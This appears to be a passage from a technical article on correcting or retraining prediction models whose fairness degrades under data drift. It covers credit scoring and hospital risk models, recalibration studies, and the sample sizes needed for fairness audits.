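The prediction loss keeps the scores accurate. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that one group's scores must move to match the other's. Suppose two applicants in group A score 0.9 and 0.7, and two in group B score 0.6 and 0.4. The best match pairs 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.7 with 0.4, so W is 0.09. If the lender's threshold is 0.3, all four get a loan and the demographic parity gap is zero, but W is still 0.09. When W reaches zero, approval rates match at every threshold, so the lender can change its threshold later without opening a gap. This is stricter than parity at one threshold, so it can reduce accuracy more.

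The transformations are invertible, so the original features can be recovered. This is meant to keep information that the classifier needs. Huang's team also tried ordinary neural networks as preprocessors, and the results depended heavily on the networks' depth and width.

Training T requires the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its inputs, because T changes the features, which change the score and therefore the loss. Huang and colleagues call the classifier a black box but assume that it returns this gradient on request. Their method therefore doesn't work with a vendor's service that returns only scores, or with a random forest, whose score stays flat and then jumps as a feature changes.

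### Tests on shifted data

An early version of the paper includes a test on artificial data with two features. The shift added 10 to both features and raised the correlation between them. The test compares a new classifier trained on the shifted data with two ways of keeping the old one.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier, no fairness correction | 91.9% | 20.3 |
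| Old classifier with AdapFair | 89.1% | 7.6 |
| Old classifier with its outputs corrected | 61.3% | 0 |

AdapFair did well, but subtracting 10 from each feature would have undone most of this shift. The shift resembles a lender's software starting to record income in a different unit, which an input transformation can easily correct. The last row has a perfect fairness gap because the old classifier predicted the negative outcome for everyone, which was correct for about 61% of them.

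The tests on recorded data use more natural shifts. In one, the classifier was trained on men's records from the Heritage Health Prize, a medical-data competition, and AdapFair adapted it to women. The result was nearly as good as a fair classifier built directly on the women's records. In another, the classifier was trained on Michigan's records from ACS Income, a US census dataset for predicting income, and AdapFair adapted it to Alabama.

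Both shifts look mild. The positive-outcome rate was 71.0% among men and 71.4% among women, and 33.9% in Michigan and 30.7% in Alabama. In the latest version of the paper, Huang and colleagues also trained three rival methods (Fair NF, Fair PCA and CFair) on the original population and applied them unchanged to the new one, while AdapFair trained on the new population. Because only AdapFair had the new data, the comparison can't separate the benefit of its design from the benefit of that data.

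The paper suggests this kind of transfer for cases where the new population lacks labels. But the prediction loss requires true outcomes, and the men-to-women test had 62,634 training records from women, more than the 50,815 records from men used for the classifier. An organisation with that much labelled data could train a new classifier.

Retraining the classifier might need less computing than training the preprocessor. In the Alabama test, the classifier had two hidden layers of 20 units, while the preprocessor had 40 such layers for each group. Huang and colleagues give no running times, so their claim that AdapFair saves resources rests on the size of the model it leaves unchanged. The claim is more plausible for large models, although every step of training the preprocessor still has to run through the whole classifier.

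### A new fairness rule

One test used a larger model, a 201-layer image network with 20 million parameters that classifies photographs of skin lesions. AdapFair cut the model's demographic parity gap between age groups from 31 to 3.5 points, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 66.0%. The gap between skin tones fell from 17.1 to 4.7 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

The difference probably comes from the data. In the test photographs, 62% of one age group had the positive label and 19% of the other, so even a perfect classifier would have had a gap of 43 points. Removing that gap forces the model to make mistakes. Our lender loses $1,000 a month for each point, so a drop of 8.9 points would cost it $8,900 a month, nearly as much as one full retraining.

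### Adding a correction to the scores

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, put the trainable part after the model. They add a correction to each score:

new score = old score + T(x)

and train T to minimise

[average difference between the new and old predictions] + λ × (fairness penalty)

This method needs only the model's scores, not its gradients, so it works with random forests. T depends on the applicant's features and not explicitly on the applicant's group, so the lender doesn't have to ask for group membership when making a decision. That matters in the United States, where explicitly using a protected attribute can count as disparate treatment. AdapFair also has a version for this situation, which applies a single transformation to everyone.

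The objective preserves accuracy even though it contains no true outcomes apart from any that the fairness penalty uses. The four-record example shows why for linear regression. The best line, y = −0.8 + 2.2x, has a total squared error of 4.80. The error of any other line is 4.80 plus the sum of squared differences between its predictions and the best line's. For y = x, the squared differences add up to 11.20, which gives the same total of 16.00 as before. The closer a line's predictions stay to the old ones, the lower its error. Ţifrea and colleagues prove that for linear regression, logistic regression and similar models, their objective has the same solution as retraining with the fairness penalty.

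The proof requires the old model to be the best fit to the data. Suppose the old line were y = x, fitted before (3, 7) arrived. The correction would then favour lines close to y = x, whose error is more than three times that of the refitted line. FRAPPÉ is therefore better suited to a change in the fairness rule than to drift. AdapFair can respond to drift because its prediction loss uses new outcomes, but it has to wait for those outcomes.

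In the FRAPPÉ experiments, adding a simple linear correction to a three-layer network gave about the same trade-offs between fairness and error as retraining the network with a fairness penalty. On the Adult income data, tracing the full range of trade-offs took 85.4 and 113.4 minutes with two retraining methods. The FRAPPÉ versions of those methods took 11.7 and 14.8 minutes, including the time to train the original model. Retraining had to start again for every value of the penalty weight λ, so a lender that needs only one value may save less.

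### Moving the thresholds

A lender can also correct outputs without training anything, by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. The strongest evidence for this method comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which covers 11 prediction tasks and more than 11,000 models. On every task, adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates.

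Whether thresholds need adjusting after drift depends on the fairness criterion. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift that differs between groups: the share of repayers changes, but repayers and defaulters look the same as before. The true and false positive rates of a fixed classifier then stay the same, so equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps don't change. The approval rate does, because

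approval rate = (share who repay) × (true positive rate) + (share who default) × (false positive rate)

If the share of repayers in group B falls from 60% to 40%, the old model in the earlier table of two groups approves 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 37.5% of group B, down from 50%. Group A's approval rate stays at 56%, so the demographic parity gap grows from 6 to 18.5 points, although the equal opportunity gap stays at 5 points.

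The same formula lets the lender work backwards from the new approval rate to the new share of repayers, without waiting for anyone to repay or default:

(37.5 − 12.5) / (75 − 12.5) = 40%

The lender can then correct the probabilities. The odds of repayment in group B were 60 to 40 and are now 40 to 60, so the lender multiplies each B applicant's odds by 0.44. This lowers an 80% chance of repayment to 64%. Finally, the lender chooses the thresholds that equalise the approval rates.

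Asiaee and Aryan tested this on the Adult data, which they resampled to create the shifts. The demographic parity gap fell from between 15 and 22 points to about 1 point or less. In the two cases with both accuracy figures, accuracy fell by 0.5 and 2.5 points. On artificial data the gap fell from 10.6 points to 2.0, but choosing new thresholds without correcting the probabilities brought it to 2.3. The correction is still useful for estimating the new error rate without labels. On the same data, closing the demographic parity gap raised the equalized odds gap from 2.9 to about 15 points, so a lender under both rules would have fixed one violation and created another.

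The method fails if the drift changes the characteristics of defaulters. If a recession makes people with good credit records default, the old true and false positive rates no longer hold, and the lender needs repayment outcomes to detect the change.

### When new thresholds help and when they harm

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests Fairlearn's threshold-adjusting tool, ThresholdOptimizer, on eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the evaluations use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. The tool narrowed the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and evaluation that started with a gap above 20 points, and widened it in three of the four that started below 5 points.

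The table shows some of the results, with gaps in percentage points.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, boosted trees | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, all groups | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, groups of 30 or more | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| Student grades, random forest, thresholds set on training data | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| Student grades, random forest, thresholds set on held-out data | 23.5 | 0.7 |
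| Farm loans, boosted trees | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| LendingClub, boosted trees | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Most of the failures at large gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a group that small can have an approval rate of 0% or 100% by chance. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the tool helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was the random forest on student grades, which had fitted its training records perfectly. Thresholds chosen on those records were therefore wrong for new students, and choosing them on held-out records fixed the problem. The widening of the gap on the farm loans has no such explanation, and it is a reason not to correct small gaps.

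The tool could also reduce accuracy. On the law-school data, it lowered accuracy by 15.9 points for boosted trees and only 1.0 point for a random forest, though it narrowed the gap by almost the same amount for both.

The LendingClub result matters most for our lender. The gap was only 2.4 points, but the model predicted default for so few people that borrowers in the lowest quarter by income were still 2.8 times as likely to get that prediction as those in the highest. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the share of predicted defaulters from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the real default rate, so low-income borrowers were treated more equally but lost loans. Narla points out that the tool also changed the goal from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, and the effect of that change can't be separated from the effect of the fairness rule in this study. A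 lender should set the goal itself and look at each group's rates as well as the ratio between them.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* reports a better result for lending. Its "group recalibration" adjusts decision thresholds for each group, unlike the recalibration of probabilities described earlier. From 2015 to 2024, it lowered the demographic parity gap by an average of 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.5).

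This study is weak evidence for keeping a model fixed. Its model was retrained every year on all earlier data, so the thresholds corrected a fresh model. The gaps between racial groups were only 1 to 3 points before correction, and the recession in the data was simulated. The reported AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, did not change. But AUC doesn't depend on the thresholds, so it can't show whether the correction made lending decisions less accurate.

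### When the model has decayed too far

New thresholds do not change the order of applicants within each group. If drift has made that order random in group B, repayers and defaulters in B have the same chance of approval at every threshold. The lender can still equalise the approval rates, but only by approving applicants in B at random. The old classifier on the artificial data was an extreme case, with no gap and no useful predictions.

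An input transformation can go further, because it can change a wrongly ranked applicant's features so that the old classifier gives a better score. But to do this, the preprocessor must learn the new relation between features and default from the same labels that retraining would use. The preprocessor is then a new model itself, and the lender pays to run both it and the old classifier.

The lender can check whether it has reached this point by training a fresh model on the latest labelled loans, correcting both models for fairness, and comparing them on loans that neither was trained on. In the earlier ledger, a correction that needed a seventh of the computing of full retraining would save about $3,400. If the corrected old model is two points less accurate than the corrected new one, its extra mistakes cost $2,000 a month and cancel the saving in less than two months.

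## What records of models in long use show

The corrections in the previous section are cheap, but a lender also needs to know how many years these corrections keep an old model usable. Hospitals have some of the best long-term records because they learn what happened to nearly every patient they treat.

Hospitals also tend to go a long time without updating their models. The developers of QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, update it every year, but Jenkins and colleagues describe yearly updates as uncommon. The second version of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, came 13 years after the first, although survival had improved so fast that the first was soon out of date.

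### The recalibration formula

Clinical researchers usually recalibrate a model with two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

ln(new p / (1 − new p)) = a + b × ln(old p / (1 − old p))

Here p is the predicted risk, and the logarithm of p / (1 − p) is its log-odds. To find a and b, the operator fits a logistic regression to recent outcomes with the old model's log-odds as the only feature. A perfectly calibrated model gives a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means the old predictions were too extreme.

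Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. When fitted to American patients from 2007 to 2009 and applied to those from 2010 to 2015, the model had an intercept of −0.754 and a slope of 0.791. With these values, the formula gives the following corrections.

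| Risk from the old model | Risk after recalibration |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 32.0% |

Every risk falls because mortality dropped from 17.8% to 13.2% between the two periods. The patients stay in the same order as long as b is positive.

The simplest version fixes b at 1 and estimates only a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Both versions use only the old predictions and the outcomes, so hospitals can pool their data without sharing patients' features.

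### Lung transplants, 2010 to 2015

The transplant model is a logistic regression with 15 parameters. American authorities use a one-year survival model of this kind to help decide who receives a donor lung, and they updated the allocation score only twice between 2005 and 2015. Using records of 10,948 patients over 24 quarters, Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model each quarter and tested it on the next quarter's patients.

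The table compares updates on the latest quarter alone with updates on the latest eight quarters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. The closed testing procedure uses a series of statistical tests to choose the smallest update that the data justify, which may be no update at all.

| Strategy | Brier score, 1 quarter | AUC, 1 quarter | Brier score, 8 quarters | AUC, 8 quarters |
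|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.608 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.607 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.114 | 0.600 |
| Refit all 15 parameters | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

Recalibrating on one quarter's data worked as well as refitting on eight quarters' data. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, or about four deaths for each parameter. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) that one of the parameters describes, so refitting on any of those quarters alone could not estimate it.

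A rule from statistics explains the pattern. Fitting k parameters to n cases adds about k/(2n) to the expected loss on new cases, because the estimates are noisy. Here is how that works out:

- Keeping a model that predicts 17.8% when the true rate is 13.2% costs about 0.008 in loss.
- Refitting 15 parameters on 456 patients adds about 0.016, twice as much as it could save by correcting that error.
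- Refitting on eight quarters adds about 0.002.
- Recalibrating the intercept on one quarter adds about 0.001.

Our lender's classifier has 16 weights and a constant, and the lender makes 2,000 loan decisions a month. If the lender had outcomes for all of them, refitting on one month of data would add about 0.004 to the classifier's loss through estimation error. Refitting is worthwhile only if the old weights now add more loss than that, not counting any loss that changing the constant would remove.

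The transplant model was weak to begin with, so the result is limited evidence about better models. Predicting a 13.2% risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.115. The model without updates scored worse than that, and the recalibrated ones scored only slightly better, so most of the gain came from correcting the average predicted risk. A model that relied more on its individual weights would lose more accuracy as they went out of date.

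The study's timing also makes all the updates look better than they would in practice. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model on patients from the first quarter of 2010 and tested it on patients from the second, but a hospital would have had to wait until 2011 to know which first-quarter patients had survived a year. The longest window was two years, so the study does not show how well a model trained on all the data since 2007, which included about 1,900 deaths by the end, would have performed.

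The paper states that refitting never surpassed recalibration. But with eight quarters of data, refitting scored better than the intercept correction on the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic (25.3 against 31.6). This statistic compares predicted and observed deaths in bands of risk, and lower is better.

Closed testing may appeal to an operator that pays a lot to release each version. With the eight-quarter window, it changed the model six times instead of 24, and its Brier score was 0.114 instead of 0.113. In our lender's ledger, each version costs $2,000 in validation, release and the risk of failure, so 18 fewer versions would save $36,000 over the six years.

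### Three surgical models, 2014 to 2023

A longer record comes from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,739,666 operations to follow three models that predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models, all random forests, on part of the 172,345 operations from 2013 and measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models did not use race as a feature.

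One copy of each model stayed unchanged. The other had a monitoring system that worked in four steps:

1. A calibration curve, which the system adjusts after each new outcome, tracks how predicted and observed risks compare.
2. The ADWIN detector raises an alarm if the calibration error grows.
3. ADWIN also returns a window of recent cases that reflect the model's current performance.
4. A statistical test on that window chooses between no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a more flexible curve.

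The system could not refit the models. Over the ten years, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

The accuracy gaps between men and women were already large at the start. Each gap is the women's figure minus the men's, in percentage points. A patient counted as high-risk if the prediction passed the threshold in the table.

| Model | Threshold | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | True positive rate gap |
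|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3.8% | 77.6% | +12.5 | +8.6 (could be chance) |
| Readmission | 8.8% | 68.0% | +9.6 | −13.8 |
| Pneumonia | 3.7% | 80.8% | +9.0 | −17.9 |

Despite the higher accuracy for women, the readmission and pneumonia models treated them worse by the equal opportunity criterion, because they missed a larger share of the women who went on to have a complication than of the men who did. Women had fewer complications, and these models flagged a smaller share of women than of men. Flagging fewer patients produces fewer false alarms, which raises accuracy when complications are rare.

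The next table shows what happened over the following ten years, first in the unchanged copies and then with recalibration.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Accuracy gap by sex | Accuracy gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Fell; recalibration did not restore it | Worsened; recalibration stabilised it | Grew; recalibration slowed the growth | No drift reported |
| Readmission | Fell; recalibration restored it | Worsened; recalibration restored it | Grew; recalibration returned it to near its starting size | Stable with and without recalibration |
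| Pneumonia | Fell; recalibration did not restore it | Worsened; recalibration stabilised it | Grew; recalibration made no difference | Grew; recalibration did not close it |

The readmission model's true positive rate ended up below its 2013 level, even though the model otherwise looks like a success. This is probably because recalibration moved some patients below the threshold for high risk. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, so recalibration had to lower the predicted risks. If it multiplied everyone's odds by 0.77 to match the new rate, a patient with a 10% risk would drop to 7.9%, below the 8.8% threshold, and no longer count as high-risk. Accuracy rises because most such patients are not readmitted, but the model misses more of those who are. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to reconsider the threshold too.

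The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell more for Black patients. In 2013 the model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap probably closed before it reversed. A team that checked the model only in the first years could have concluded that it was becoming fairer. Recalibration raised accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap.

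Recalibration also left the pneumonia model with a wider calibration gap between the sexes than the unchanged copy had in later years. In the unchanged copy, calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, so the two groups became more alike. Recalibration helped men more, which widened the gap again. The readmission model showed a similar pattern, but it was statistically unclear. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because men had 91% of the operations. Suppose a model overstates men's risk by 2 percentage points and is right about women. A single correction fitted to everyone would lower all predicted risks by about 1.8 points, making the predictions nearly right for men but 1.8 points too low for women.

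Davis and colleagues detected no difference between the updated and unchanged copies of the pneumonia model in the accuracy gap between men and women (P = 0.73 to 0.75). Their discussion says that updating alleviated some of the drift in this gap, but the test contradicts that and is the better evidence.

The study used a strict threshold of P < 0.01 but did not adjust for the number of tests. Nine measures, three models, two kinds of group and two copies of each model gave about 108 trends in gaps to test, and about one of these would pass the threshold by chance. Most of the reported drift is therefore probably real.

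### Records that include retraining

Neither hospital study retrained a model on its full history. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) did, for a model that predicts the winner of a team video game from the characters each side picks. The paper replays 2.8 years of use, in which the game's makers released 36 new versions, about one a month. The table shows how much accuracy each policy loses compared with retraining on all past games after every version.

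| Policy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Never change anything | 1.00 |
| Keep the weights, refresh the statistics they use after every version | 0.64 |
| Retrain every six versions, refresh in between | 0.06 |
| Retrain every three versions, refresh in between | 0.02 |

Refreshing the statistics, which needs no training, recovered about a third of the loss, and retraining twice a year recovered nearly all of it. At our lender's $1,000 a month per point, though, retraining that often would cost more than it saved. Six retrainings at $10,000 each would cost $60,000, while never changing the model would lose about $34,000 over the 2.8 years.

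The same paper has a second model that uses records of individual players, which go out of date much faster. With week-old records, the model loses a fifth of the accuracy that player data add, and with month-old records it loses 40%. Updating the records every day fixes this, and doesn't require retraining the model either.

Retraining helped more in forecasting the heat that buildings draw from a shared network. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compares eight trained forecasting methods with and without retraining when a drift detector raised an alarm. Retraining lowered the average error in every year from 2021 to 2024. In 2023 the error fell by about a seventh, from 22.9% to 19.7% of the average load. Retraining all eight methods took three minutes.

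Neither the number of drift alarms in a year nor a direct measure of how far the data had shifted predicted how much retraining helped that year, so a lender can't judge the value of retraining by counting alarms. Two large forecasting models trained only on data from outside this network had errors 3 to 5 percentage points lower than those of the eight methods, even after the eight were retrained. For some forecasting tasks, an operator may be able to replace the model it keeps retraining with one that needs no local training.

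*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) supports the simpler corrections. Its experiment ran nine updating policies on 60 data streams for each kind of drift. When drift made the model worse, the policies that only moved the decision threshold did best. When the drift was a change of language that hardly affected the model, scheduled retraining led to three unnecessary retrainings. A policy that retrained only on strong evidence avoided these but reacted late when the model did get worse, because it checked only about 25 labelled cases in each window. The experiment did not follow models through years of use, so it gives little evidence of how threshold changes hold up over a decade.

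### Whether full retraining keeps gaps closed

Davis and colleagues note that the American College of Surgeons retrains its model for comparing hospitals every six months and has updated its public risk calculator several times. Fairness did not guide the timing or evaluation of those updates. None of the studies above tracks how the gaps between groups change over repeated full retraining, so the evidence here is more indirect.

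The results of retraining depend on which years of data the operator includes. Women's share of the veterans' operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. Training data from all eleven years would be 9.1% women, below their current share. Using only the latest year would give the right share but include only about 18,000 operations on women instead of 159,000, with fewer than 450 cases of pneumonia among them. Reweighting the full history would correct the share, as long as the old records still describe today's patients.

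For settings where survival improves over time, Jenkins and colleagues describe other researchers' compromise of training on all the data and then recalibrating the overall level of risk on a recent part of it. This keeps the large sample and corrects the average, but it again applies the same correction to everyone.

Retraining can also change a model's predictions differently for different groups. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, examined a random forest that predicts which newly unemployed people in Germany will stay unemployed for more than a year. The forest did not use citizenship as a feature. They fitted one small decision tree to its predictions for German citizens and another to its predictions for everyone else. Earlier spells on benefits mattered most in both trees, but age appeared only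 in the tree for Germans, where it raised the predicted risk. If the link between age and unemployment changed, a retrained forest might change its predictions mostly for one group.

Schenk and Kern also warn that drift is harder to detect when it begins in a small group. If a model's error rate rises by 5 percentage points for women, who are 9% of the patients, the overall error rate rises by only 0.45 points. An alarm set on overall performance would probably not go off, so the operator would not retrain.

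### Retraining on the model's own labels

Full retraining carries a further risk when the model supplies some of its own training labels. A lender might use its model to label the applicants it refused, since it never learns their true outcomes. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) analysed the case where applicants also change their behaviour in response to the model.

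In each round, applicants see the previous model and improve their features if the benefit is worth the effort. The improvement is real, so more of them qualify. The operator labels these applicants with its current model, adds a few human-labelled records, and retrains on all the data collected so far.

In the paper's illustration, the training data start with four people, two of them qualified. Four new applicants improve their features enough that the model accepts them all and labels them positive, though only three are qualified. Two more people are labelled by hand, one of them positive. Seven of the ten records are now positive, when correct labels would have given six. The retrained model accepts applicants more readily, so it gives even more positive labels in the next round. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round and, if there are few enough hand-labelled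 records, approaches 100%.

One proposed remedy uses the model's probabilities to assign labels. If the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of being qualified, the operator labels that applicant positive with probability 0.7 instead of always doing so. This stops the acceptance rate from climbing.

Their theorem on fairness concerns two groups that are identical except that the people who label the data underrate group B relative to group A. It measures unfairness by the demographic parity gap, and the result depends on how the operator labels each group:

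| Labels for group A | Labels for group B | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model's decisions | Model's decisions | Group B stays behind until the model accepts everyone |
| Drawn from probabilities | Drawn from probabilities | The gap stays the same |
| Drawn from probabilities | Model's decisions | The gap shrinks to zero, then grows in group B's favour |

So unfairness falls and then rises only if the operator uses different methods to label the two groups. For example, if group A's acceptance rate stays at 60% and group B's starts at 40% and rises 10 points a round, the gap is zero after two rounds and 40 points after six, twice its original size. Xie and Zhang suggest stopping retraining when the gap is smallest, which was after five rounds on one of their datasets. The operator would have to stop even if the data kept drifting.

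Another test of the basic process used German credit records, with 20 model-labelled records for each hand-labelled one. The acceptance rate rose throughout, while the share of applicants who were actually qualified fell after the first round. The theorem assumes that the relation between features and outcomes never changes, although such a change is the usual reason to retrain. It points to a risk in automatic labels, but doesn't show that retraining on true outcomes would behave the same way.

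Another of their theorems covers a lender that imposes equal acceptance rates in every round. If applicants know the thresholds accurately enough, group B would still have the lower acceptance rate without the constraint. The constraint keeps the actual rates equal, but the underlying difference would reappear if the lender dropped the constraint, for instance after a change in the law.

### Causes that a record cannot separate

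The two copies of each surgical model made predictions for the same operations, so any difference between them comes from recalibration. The unchanged copy's decline is much harder to explain, because patients, treatments and the way staff record diagnoses all changed over the ten years.

A gap can change even when the model stays equally accurate for every kind of patient. Suppose a model is right about 90% of minor operations and 70% of major ones. If the share of women's operations that are minor rises from half to 70%, its accuracy for women rises from 80% to 84%. Women's share of the veterans' operations grew by half during the study, so it is plausible that the mix of women's operations changed too.

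Some of the apparent drift may be error that was present from the start. Four of the 12 recalibrations happened in 2014, the first year after training. The pneumonia model predicted about 8% more cases than occurred in its 2013 test data, so its first recalibration may have corrected an existing error. Four more recalibrations came in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed which patients had surgery and how they fared. The quarterly figures for women are also uncertain because each is based on fewer than 40 deaths.

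Models in real use add a further difficulty because people act on their predictions. If a model flags a patient and nurses prevent the pneumonia, the record will show a false alarm, and retraining on it would teach the model that such patients are safe. This problem didn't affect the surgical models, because Davis and colleagues ran them on past records and nobody acted on the predictions. For the same reason, their study can't show how recalibration would affect patients' care. They cite a sepsis model in actual use that raised 43% more alerts early in the pandemic and that hospitals temporarily switched off.

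Factories have an advantage here because they know when they replaced a tool or serviced a machine. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that checks the models at each plant every week. It retrains them after such a change, after a drop in performance, or once enough new data have arrived. If only one of two linked models gets worse, the system retrains that one and keeps the other.

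But at each retraining, the system also trains several types of model and keeps the one that does best on past data. If forecasts then improve, the plant can't tell whether the new data or the new type of model caused the improvement unless it also retrains the old type on the same data and compares the two.

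## How an audit can tell whether an update kept fairness

Davis and colleagues could follow small changes in fairness because they had records of 1.7 million operations. A lender checking last month's update has far fewer cases, and a fairness gap measured on a small sample can be far from the true gap.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the lender tests its model on 500 people in each group who would repay, and the model approves 80% of them. A rate p measured on n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the two groups add up. In 95% of samples, the measured equal opportunity gap will be within

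1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.05

of the true gap, or 5 percentage points. If the test finds a gap of 3 points, the true gap could be anything from 8 points to 2 points in the other direction. A margin of 2 points takes about 3,070 people per group, and a real 2-point gap could still escape notice. By the formula of Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 6,280 per group.

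Only people who would repay count towards this gap. In Singh and colleagues' example with census data, checking true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as checking demographic parity. Our lender's difficulty is getting enough people from the smaller group. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and 60% of them would repay. Group A then supplies nine times as many people, so nearly all the sampling error comes from B. For a margin of 2 points, the lender needs about 1,710 repayers from B, which takes 28,500 applicants, or 14 months of decisions.

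A small sample also can't show that nothing changed. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses equivalence testing, in which a model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside a tolerance band. If the interval is too wide to fit, the verdict is "Insufficient Information". With a band of 3 points on either side of zero, no model could pass the test on 500 people per group, because the interval is 10 points wide.

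Verdicts close to the limit can change even when nobody retrains the model. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) ran trained models at different numerical precisions and with different serving software. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit, 6 changed in at least one setup, while none of the other 43 did. A lender should therefore test a new version in the setup it will use for real applicants.

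### Testing both versions on the same people

The lender can measure how much an update changed the gap by scoring the same people with both versions. Everyone on whom the versions agree then adds exactly zero to the change, so only the disagreements cause uncertainty. Testing each version on a separate sample would instead include the errors of four measured rates. If the same people are scored, each group has n repayers, and the versions disagree on a share d of them, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(2d/n). The table uses d = 4%.

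| What the lender measures | Margin with 500 repayers per group | Repayers per group for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of one version | 5.0 points | 3,070 |
| Change in the gap, separate samples | 7.0 points | 6,150 for each version |
| Change in the gap, same people | 2.5 points | 770 |

The last row depends on about 20 people in each group. If the new version approves 12 of group B's 20 and refuses the other 8, B's true positive rate rises by 4 in 500, or 0.8 percentage points.

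Comparing two versions of a model on the same cases also saves labels, because only the cases where they disagree need them. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a system that tests every new version of a model. If two versions differ on a tenth of cases, checking the change in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes 2,188 labels instead of about 21,900.

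*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests an update by running the old and new versions of a model on live data and labelling a sample of the cases where they disagree. For harmless updates that changed more than 1% of predictions, the method needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling cases regardless of agreement. It needed no labels for 56% of the harmless updates, because the versions disagreed too rarely for accuracy to have dropped by a full percentage point. Most of these updates were unusually mild because they changed only a model's last layer. Fine-tuned language models disagreed with their old versions on up to 31% of cases.

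The method certifies accuracy, but similar reasoning bounds the change in a fairness gap. If the two versions disagree on 0.5% of applicants in each group, and 60% of each group would repay, then at most 0.83% of the repayers in each group got a different decision. The equal opportunity gap therefore can't have changed by more than 1.7 points, regardless of which applicants would repay.

With larger updates, the old and new versions disagree about some people whom the old version refused, so the lender has no outcomes for them. It would have to lend to some of them as a test, or make assumptions about whether they would repay.

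### Audits with a known answer

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, measured how often a paired audit reaches the right conclusion. They simulated logistic regression models over ten reporting periods while the data drifted. In each simulated history, they kept one copy of the first model frozen and let the other change under an updating policy. Because they wrote the simulation, they could calculate the true change in the gap. They then audited each history 100 times at each of three sample sizes, drawing new people each time.

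Each audit subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's gap, ignoring which group is ahead, and averages the difference over the ten periods. The result counts as an increase in the gap if the whole 95% interval is above 0.5 points, a reduction if it is all below −0.5 points, and no material change if it is all within half a point of zero. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

The table covers 20 histories in which the drift affected one group and the updates followed a fixed schedule.

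| People per period | True positive rate gap: correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | False positive rate gap: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 3.9% | 0.15% | 95.95% | 67.2% |
| 5,000 | 29.8% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| 20,000 | 56.6% | 0.1% | 43.3% | 85.5% |

Even with 200,000 labelled people over the ten periods, more than two in five audits of the true positive rate gap were inconclusive. The smaller group was a fifth of the population, and fewer than half of all people had the positive outcome. In one audit with 1,250 people per period, only 100 to 128 people in each period counted towards that group's true positive rate.

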